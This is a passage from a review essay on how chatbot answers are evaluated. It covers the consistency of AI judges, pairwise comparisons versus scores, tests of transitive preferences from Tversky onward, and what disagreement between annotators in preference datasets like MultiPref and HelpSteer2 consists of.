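They also showed that this weakness could affect a leaderboard. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots climbed considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. The researchers computed the score-based ranking by turning scores into wins, losses and ties, so coarseness may have hidden some of the effect here as well. Comparing each chatbot's mean score before and after the rewriting would be a cleaner test, because the mean would reveal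 a bias that ties conceal on single pairs.

### Close calls, repeated fifty times

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how consistent an AI judge's verdicts are when it judges the same answers repeatedly. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI models each compared the same pair of answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own most common verdict. The median question had a rate of 4 to 6%, but more than a quarter of the questions exceeded 20%. One reasoning question reached 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

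Averaged over the questions, the scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan notes that neither judge's scores significantly favoured either set of answers, and infers that comparisons create winners where the judge sees no real difference in quality.

That significance test was for a difference between the two chatbots' scores over all 29 questions. Their overall scores could easily be equal even if each chatbot was better on some questions. Gaps on single questions should be compared with the noise in the scores, which had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Averaging 50 scores reduces this to 0.085, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.12. If the two answers to every question were equally good, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The observed gaps are two to four times as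 large, so the scores do reflect some small preferences.

Judges can also compare answers consistently when the difference between them is small. With a gap of 0.36 and noise of 0.6 in each score, subtracting one score from the other would favour the better answer about 66% of the time, but the judges' comparisons matched their own majority about 86% of the time. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that people ordered two circles more reliably than their separate estimates did.

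Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan treats this as a bias towards the answer shown first, but GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A answers, so it may have been favouring its own style. Fifty repetitions reduce judgement noise but don't remove either bias. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions, and rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. Yagubyan calculates that a developer needs 11 repetitions for a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial majority. That figure is useful for making verdicts repeatable, but it doesn't measure whether they are correct.

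Scores were not especially stable either. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and 45% of the variance in scores came from the judge giving the same answer different marks. The same noise would be a much smaller share with a mixture of good and bad answers, but the judges gave nearly all of these answers high marks, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. That left little real variation to measure and little room at the top of the scale to express it. The comparisons alone would not have shown that the marks were so high.

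### Accurate or only coarse

Testing whether scores or comparisons are more accurate, and not just more consistent, requires an outside standard. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, used human relevance grades for documents found by search engines as the standard. They had GPT-4o judge the same documents by several methods and measured how often it put two documents in the same order as the human grades.

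Comparisons matched the human grades best. When one document had the top human grade for its query and the other was irrelevant, the order based on GPT-4o's comparisons matched the human order 91% of the time, against 79% for its grades on a four-point scale. When both documents were relevant but one had a higher grade, comparisons still matched 71% of the time. Yes-or-no judgements of relevance tied on 77% of those pairs because they were too coarse to show the difference. The methods weren't tested on quite equal terms, because the comparison-based order used each document's wins in several pairings, while each grade came from a single judgement.

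The result changed when Arabzadeh and Clarke used the same judgements to rank whole search engines. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each ranking matched the one from human grades in three years of an annual competition. The four-point grades scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.89, and the comparisons scored 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82. Even the yes-or-no judgements, which scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90, did better than the comparisons in two of the three years.

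A method that was worse at ordering pairs of documents could thus be better at ordering search engines. This is probably partly because a search engine's score is an average over dozens of queries, so ties and small errors on single documents matter less. The measure Arabzadeh and Clarke used also leaves irrelevant documents out of the ideal list of results. A grade of 0 identifies those documents, whereas a count of wins has no cut-off for irrelevance.

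## Experiments that test whether preferences are transitive

A developer who ranks answers by comparisons has to assume that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge might instead prefer C to A, and then giving each answer a single score could not represent all three preferences. Majority preferences can form the same kind of cycle even when each voter's preferences are transitive.

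Seeing such a cycle once proves little, because noise produces cycles too. The judge of the sky question, for example, picks A over B with probability 0.90, B over C with probability 0.73 and A over C with probability 0.96, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the verdicts "A over B, B over C, C over A" have probability 0.90 × 0.73 × 0.04, or 2.6%, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.10 × 0.27 × 0.96, also 2.6%. About one set of verdicts in nineteen is therefore cyclic, although the judge's utilities never change order. If the three answers are equally good, each verdict is equally likely to go either way, and a quarter of all sets are cyclic.

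### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Researchers test whether win probabilities are transitive, estimating them from repeated comparisons. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

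The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps and a larger gap means a higher win probability. The same holds for any model that gives each answer one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each. If some answers are noisier than others, the strong condition can fail. Suppose three answers have typical scores of 2, 1 and 0, with normal noise whose standard deviation is 0.5 for the first two and 5 for the last. The top answer beats the middle one 92% of the time, and the middle one beats the bottom one 58% of the time, but the top answer beats the bottom one only 65% of the time, because the bottom answer's noise is large compared with the gap in their scores. The weak condition still holds, as it always does with normal noise.

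A judge's ranking can also change between occasions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and over a term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her choices over the term violate even the weak condition, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

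Such mixtures of rankings must still satisfy a rule called the triangle inequality. If A beats B on 90% of occasions and B beats C on 73%, at least one of these fails on at most 10% + 27% = 37% of occasions. Both hold on the other 63% or more, so A must rank above C on those occasions. The table lists this rule with the other conditions.

| Condition | Required chance that A beats C | When the other two are 0.90 and 0.73 | When both are 0.67 |
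|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | the value at which the odds multiply | exactly 0.96 | exactly 0.80 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the two | at least 0.90 | at least 0.67 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 |
| Mixture of rankings | at least their sum minus 1 | at least 0.63 | at least 0.33 |

The judge introduced earlier, who chose A over C only 60% of the time, satisfies the weak condition, but no mixture of rankings could produce that judge's choices.

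### People choosing between gambles

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the usual citation for cycles in individual people's preferences. Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $28.00 to $22.40 in 2007 dollars. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and take the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but to notice a difference of 4/24 and take the better chance when they compared the two extremes, which would make their choices form a cycle. Tversky pretested 18 students and selected eight who seemed to choose this way. Each of the eight then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, and Tversky reported that five of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

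In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in the significance test, and correcting it left one violation out of eight. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports three violations, based on more accurate methods that statisticians developed later.

Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the condition because someone whose ranking changes from day to day can violate it. They tested the triangle inequalities instead and found one significant violation among Tversky's eight students. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations in simulations, so the low count was not simply due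 to a weak test.

Their data also show that counting cycles is misleading. The two datasets that failed the test contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of a possible 100, while another student's choices contained 49 and still fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak but objects that the triangle inequalities use only overall proportions. Suppose that a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 of 100 sessions, and makes the opposite choices in the other 34. Every session is cyclic, but the person chooses A over C in 34% of sessions, just above the 32% that the inequality requires. Regenwetter and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that each choice is independent of the others. Birnbaum tested this assumption on their data and found that, for 15 of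 the 18 students, choices were more similar between repetitions close together in time than between repetitions far apart. One student's choices passed the test although the same cycle of four gambles appeared in 12 of the 20 repetitions.

Birnbaum instead asks each question twice in a session and uses the reversals to measure error. If a person answers against their true preference with probability $e$, two answers to the same question differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. A person with a fixed ranking and that error rate would still produce a cycle on 9% of triples. After allowing for such errors in a study of 327 people, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences.

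The latest reply, by Ranyard and colleagues, is less favourable to transitivity. Across four replications of Tversky's experiment, they report strong statistical evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter. Many of these people's choices fit a model in which a person weighs the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. Some participants had been screened in a way similar to Tversky's, which inflates these shares. Real cycles probably occur in a minority of people, on gambles that Tversky designed to produce them.

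Huang and colleagues cite Tversky for the claim that human preferences often contain cycles, but gambles with two numerical features are unusually likely to reveal cycles, so they are weak evidence about chatbot answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the 2024 paper that introduced the circular model described earlier, tested it on cycles its researchers constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that an AI had rated on several criteria. They switched criteria from pair to pair, so an answer might beat one answer on honesty and lose to the next on helpfulness. Success on such data shows that a model can represent cycles, but neither this work nor the gamble experiments tested whether one person's judgments of chatbot answers form cycles. Testing that would require the same person to compare all three pairs among the same three answers many times. In a dataset with one judgment per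 pair, often from different people, a cycle could reflect noise or the majority's preferences rather than any one person's.

### AI judges and the order of the answers

Comparisons are easier to repeat with an AI judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Developers use it to rank chatbots by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. For several trios of chatbots, two older OpenAI models judged every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers averaged the probabilities that the judge gave to each answer and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The table gives the share of instructions on which the three verdicts were inconsistent, first with ties and then without them.

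| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One clearly best, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The figures that include ties overstate intransitivity. They count cases in which A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. A perfect Bradley-Terry judge would produce such cases if A scored 0.08 above B and B scored 0.08 above C, which gives win probabilities of 0.52 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.54 for A over C. Without ties, the rates fall below 3% and GPT-3.5-Turbo no longer looks worse than GPT-4-Turbo.

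Many of the inconsistencies occur where the judge shows position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three close chatbots, its verdicts were inconsistent for only 1 of the 217 instructions where no verdict depended on the order of the answers, and for 67 of the other 588. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the cycles, since nearly equal answers make a judge both more sensitive to order and more prone to cycles. When Xu and colleagues had the judge reason step by step first, its verdicts depended less on order, but the number of cycles without ties rose from 23 to 47. They conclude that the judge's own criteria are partly cyclic. Random variation in the written reasoning could also explain the rise.

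When Xu and colleagues compared whole chatbots and averaged over both orders, they found no cycles, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. They used each of 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Differences of a few points are enough to reorder chatbots of similar quality. Average win rates also need not fit the Bradley-Terry model, even if the judge follows it on every instruction.

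The remedy was to compare every chatbot with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per chatbot therefore worked well once it was based on comparisons with many opponents.

Other studies report very different rates of inconsistency. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The 4.7% is about what the noisy but transitive judge of the sky question would produce. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that are part of any cycle when many answers are compared. It also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and a tie links two answers in both directions,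 so one win and two ties are enough to put three answers in a cycle.

Stronger models seem to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between a model's capability and its probability of producing a cycle. Part of this correlation reflects position bias. Without the six most biased models, it weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

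### One ranking with noise, or several rankings

The dispute about Tversky's students also arises for language models. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings to Llama models' choices, and the mixture usually described them better. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) study the same idea with far more data in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people should be sacrificed to a runaway car, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, several times each.

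The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers put the items in order of Borda count and calculated, for every three items $i$, $j$ and $k$ in that order, the shortfall

$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\;0\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the observed share of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$. For the judge with win rates of 0.90, 0.73 and 0.60, the shortfall is 0.30. Some shortfall arises by chance, even from a judge with one ranking. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve on which the win probability never falls as the gap in Borda count grows. They then used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial datasets with the same number of verdicts per pair.

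The real shortfall was significantly larger than the artificial ones for nearly every model and task. This was still true when each wording and order was analysed separately, so neither wording nor order explains the difference. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for one model on cities to 0.09 for another on the car dilemmas. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

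This test rejects the hypothesis that each item has one fixed score to which the model adds independent, identically distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues state the conclusion more broadly, as ruling out any random utility model. But in economics that term commonly covers any distribution of utilities, including their own mixture of rankings. The test also can't exclude a single ranking in which some items are noisier than others, like the erratic answer earlier, or in which the errors on different items are correlated. They acknowledge the problem of correlated noise. The curve based on Borda counts is an approximation that works best when the scores are close together, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

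Their alternative gives the model several sets of Bradley-Terry scores. For each verdict, the model picks set $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then either tosses a coin, with probability $\alpha_k$, or follows that set's scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra scores were just fitting noise by hiding all the verdicts on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes. They plot these gains but don't report them as numbers.

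Better prediction doesn't establish that the models have several rankings. On the cities, the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two sets of scores, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main one. A simpler description is that this model has one ranking and is very unsure about Denver, which would amount to independent noise with a wider spread for that city. The fit also settled on a single set of scores in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so several rankings can't explain the excess violations that the test had found in all eight. A fairer comparison would include a single ranking with a separate noise level for each item.

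Birnbaum's objection about proportions applies here too, because the method uses only the number of wins for each pair. A language model processes each query separately, so a researcher can't check whether one ranking persists through a session. Asking for all three verdicts in one conversation would create a session, but the model's earlier answers would then be part of its input, and its later answers might be consistent only for that reason.

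### How much a single score loses

When three verdicts form a cycle, even the best ranking gets exactly one of them wrong. With three answers per prompt, a model that gives each answer a single score must therefore get at least about 1% of the verdicts wrong when the cycle rate is 2.9%, and about 5% when it is 15.3%. Much of this error comes from noise that no model could predict.

Training results also suggest that loops in preference data do little harm. Adding a cyclic component to a reward model gave Huang and colleagues only the modest gain mentioned earlier. When Yu and colleagues removed the verdicts responsible for loops, about a fifth of the training data, the resulting judge produced fewer loops (50.5% instead of 64.3% on their measure), but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

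The problem is worse for anyone who relies on the size of the gaps between scores. A single score can put nearly every pair in the right order and still misstate the win probabilities. The excess shortfalls that Chawla and colleagues measured reach nine percentage points on average for some models. Cycles were most common among chatbots of similar quality, so a developer choosing between several strong answers will encounter them more often than average, though the choice usually matters least in those cases.

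### Whether ratings remove the inconsistency

Ratings can't form a cycle if each answer keeps one number, however inconsistent the judge is. Suppose a judge's scores for three equally good answers are pure noise. If the judge scores each answer once, the scores always yield an order. If the judge scores the answers afresh for every pair, a quarter of the triples are cyclic, the same as if a coin toss decided each pair. The judge is just as inconsistent in the first case, but the inconsistency would show up only as a different order when the judge scored the answers again.

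Averaging can hide changing standards in the same way. Suppose a judge ranks three answers as Ana did on the first day, as Ben did on the second and as Cleo did on the third, and each day rates them 5, 3 and 1 from best to worst. The majority of comparisons over the three days form the same cycle as those three people's votes, but every answer has an average rating of 3, so the answers look interchangeable. If the developer groups the ratings by day, they show the three rankings, which win rates alone can't reveal.

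Rating answers one at a time could remove a cycle like Tversky's, which arises because people ignore small differences between the two options they are comparing. The ratings would then give an order that contradicts some of the same person's direct choices, and we couldn't tell from the ratings whether they or the choices better reflect what the person wants.

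## Datasets with several annotators per item: what disagreement consists of

When two of four annotators choose one answer and two choose the other, they may all be indifferent, they may all find the case hard, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposite views. If they are indifferent, either answer will do. If the case is hard, the developer should collect more verdicts or more careful ones. If there are two camps, collecting more verdicts won't produce an answer that suits both.

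Suppose the four annotators also rate both answers from 1 to 5, then rate them again a week later. Each cell gives the first answer's rating, then the second's.

| Annotator | Indifferent, both weeks | Hard case, week 1 | Hard case, week 2 | Two camps, week 1 | Two camps, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 5 | 4, 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
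| 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

One round of ratings is enough to identify indifference, unless annotators also give two 3s when they are unsure. One round can't distinguish the hard case from the two camps, because their week 1 ratings are identical. In week 2, annotators 1 and 3 change sides on the hard case, but nobody changes sides in the two camps.

Comparisons also hide indifference if annotators have to pick a winner. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when each verdict is a forced choice by an anonymous annotator, an even split fits lasting disagreement, a hard case and indifference equally well. With repeated verdicts, researchers can detect lasting disagreement by taking how often two different annotators disagree and subtracting how often one annotator contradicts an earlier verdict. The result is 50% minus 0 for a large population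 in two equal camps, and 50% minus 50% for both the hard case and indifference. To recognise indifference, researchers need something else, such as an option to declare a tie or decline to choose.

### Two datasets with individual verdicts

Public preference datasets usually contain one verdict per pair, or several verdicts merged into one label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual verdicts behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these ratings into comparisons, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything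 larger as a significant one.

A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted Cohen's kappa, an agreement measure that gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

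These figures don't establish that people disagree less when they rate. An annotator who finds one answer slightly better can say so in MultiPref, but may give both answers a 4 in HelpSteer2, and that tie doesn't count as contradicting another annotator's preference. Ties commonly hide preferences in this way. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also had annotators compare the HelpSteer2 answers directly, and found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. "Significant" also refers to an annotator's choice of words in MultiPref, but to a two-point gap in HelpSteer2.

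Larger panels are also more likely to disagree. If each annotator independently picks the same favourite 85% of the time, a panel of three will split on 38% of pairs, a panel of four on 48% and a panel of five on 56%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators. MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and its 189 annotators included screened experts, whereas about 1,000 US crowdworkers rated the answers in HelpSteer2.

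Even within one format, the disagreement rate depends heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, human judges gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories the same way. The table leaves out two causes that occurred in at most 5% of cases.

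| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

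The percentages add up to more than 100 because disagreement about one pair can have several causes. In a typical disagreement caused by length, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. In a disagreement caused by unclear instructions, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt.

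Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The samples are small, and even with 100 pairs, the 38% for length has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

A bigger problem is that the taxonomy has no category for an annotator who wavered or clicked the wrong button. Its "errors" are mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did. Coders who look at a split pair will usually find some difference in length or format that could explain the split. But pairs on which annotators agreed often differ in length too, and the coders read only diverging pairs, so they couldn't check whether such differences were more common in those pairs. The taxonomy is therefore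 useful for identifying what people might disagree over, but it is weak evidence of how many splits reflect lasting differences of taste.

### Reward models on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with a single majority label per pair and once with every annotator's label. They then measured each model's confidence, meaning the win probability it gave to the answer it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

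| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all verdicts | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Annotators mostly declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

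On MultiPref, the models were as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones, but on HelpSteer2 they were slightly less confident about diverging pairs. Each group contains between 69 and 298 pairs, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

Majority labels are likely to make a preference model overconfident, because they record a three-to-one split as if everyone had agreed. If annotators always divide three to one in favour of the more detailed answer, a model trained on majority labels learns to predict that the more detailed answer is always preferred. Training on every annotator's label would instead teach it to predict that preference 75% of the time.

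Training on all verdicts reduced the models' confidence on agreed pairs as well as diverging ones, and diverging pairs still didn't stand out. One likely reason is that a reward model must predict from the text which pairs will divide people, and it computes every score from the same learned features. If annotators usually prefer detailed answers, the model will also give a high score to a detailed answer on a prompt where half of them wanted something short.

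Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap indicates that annotators are split. They calculated how often a randomly drawn pair with significant preferences on both sides would have a smaller gap than a randomly drawn pair without them. For their single-score models, this happened 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

An AI judge did no better on MultiPref, declaring a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A chatbot that refuses whenever some users would want it to will therefore tend to lose in such evaluations.

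At least some splits are predictable from the text, since Zhang and colleagues' own models, which predict a spread as well as a score, identified split pairs better than chance. Equal confidence on split and unanimous pairs would not be a fault if splits were due only to chance. For example, if every annotator picked a shared favourite 85% of the time on every pair, nothing in the text could distinguish the unanimous pairs from the split ones.

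### Clusters in the ratings

If annotators belong to camps, their ratings should form clusters with few ratings in between. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, looked for this pattern in the same two datasets. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, 28.2% had separated clusters of ratings, and 24.3% had both low and high ratings. The shares for correctness were nearly the same. In MultiPref, annotators chose opposite winners on 45.6% of pairs, and 11.4% of pairs had polarised verdicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement is often clustered or polarised, rather than a matter of small fluctuations around an average.

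With only a few ratings per answer, however, chance can also produce apparent clusters. *TASTE* (2026), which presents a dataset of designers' preferences, recommends comparing observed agreement with what random raters would produce before training on any such data. A stricter comparison uses raters who share one opinion and differ only by noise. Suppose every annotator has a 2% chance of giving an answer a 1, a 6% chance of a 2, 20% of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 22% of a 5. This distribution has a single peak, so any clusters would arise by chance. The table shows how often the three patterns would appear. Clusters count as separated when there is an unused mark between them, marks of 1 and 2 count as low, and marks of 4 and 5 count as high.

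| Pattern | HelpSteer2 helpfulness | Noise, three annotators | Noise, four annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at least two points apart | 43.5% | 40% | 55% |
| Separated clusters | 28.2% | 23% | 22% |
| Both low and high ratings | 24.3% | 21% | 28% |

Most of the pattern could therefore arise without annotators being split into camps. Separated clusters are somewhat more common in the real data, which suggests some division, but this could also be because ratings spread more widely for some real answers than for others.

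Differences in how annotators use the scale can also look like polarisation. A harsh annotator can give an answer a 2 and a generous one can give it a 4, even if they agree on how it compares with other answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were one of the two extreme marks ranged from 10% to 81%.

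Wang and colleagues argue that the format alone can't have caused the clusters, because annotators agreed fully on harmlessness in 87% of MultiPref cases. This high agreement is evidence against widespread random clicking. But annotators can also easily agree on harmlessness when neither answer contains anything harmful, as must be true for most everyday questions.

### Error, taste or no settled preference

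Developers have often treated disagreement as error and removed it. For the direct comparisons of HelpSteer2 answers, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 and kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points, then dropped pairs whose average rounded to 0. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Filtering for agreement almost guarantees such a rise, so it doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The filter removes a pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 whether the annotators were confused or had opposing preferences.

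Noise of a realistic size could still produce about as many splits as MultiPref contains. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about users, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Someone who picks a fixed favourite 85% of the time would repeat a verdict about 74% of the time. As calculated earlier, four such people with identical tastes would split on 48% of pairs, close to the 45.6% of MultiPref pairs with opposite verdicts. The study can't settle how noisy MultiPref's annotators were, because it had only ten participants, who judged another kind of answer and didn't have MultiPref's option of a tie.

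The same caution applies to differences between groups. Two of MultiPref's four annotators on each pair were crowdworkers and two were experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Noise alone could produce this rate without any conflict between experts and the crowd: if all four annotators shared a favourite and each independently picked it 82% of the time, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of such pairs. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all pairs.

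Jha also found that the expert and crowd majorities differed about as often when the two chatbots were far apart in overall quality (51%) as when they were close (48%). This is harder to explain by noise, because annotators should waver less when one answer is much better. But a chatbot's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of a single answer, so the result is modest evidence for differences in taste.

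Carelessness seems unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how annotators read the answers, and found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators discussed why their labels differed. They often decided that both labels were right at once, and attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid interpretations. Toxicity labels are not preferences, and people may be slow to call their own labels mistakes, but this method allows for error as an explanation, which Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy didn't.

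These results are consistent with a mixture of error and taste. Noise is large enough to account for many of the splits between annotators, but it can't account for all of them, because some are predictable from the text. It isn't known whether the disagreement is mostly error or mostly taste, because finding out would take repeated verdicts from the same people on the same pairs.

A further possibility is that annotators sometimes have no settled preference and make one up when asked, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points between two prompts with the same meaning.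 Such inconsistency should be distinguished from differences of opinion between groups of annotators, which are not noise.

But filtering out inconsistent people can also remove a point of view. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators had rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those excluded. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

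Repeated verdicts also can't separate differences in taste from different readings of the instructions. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would judge consistently, so they would appear to differ in taste, although clearer instructions might bring them to agree.

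## Voting records from Chatbot Arena: ties, "both are bad" and shifting standards

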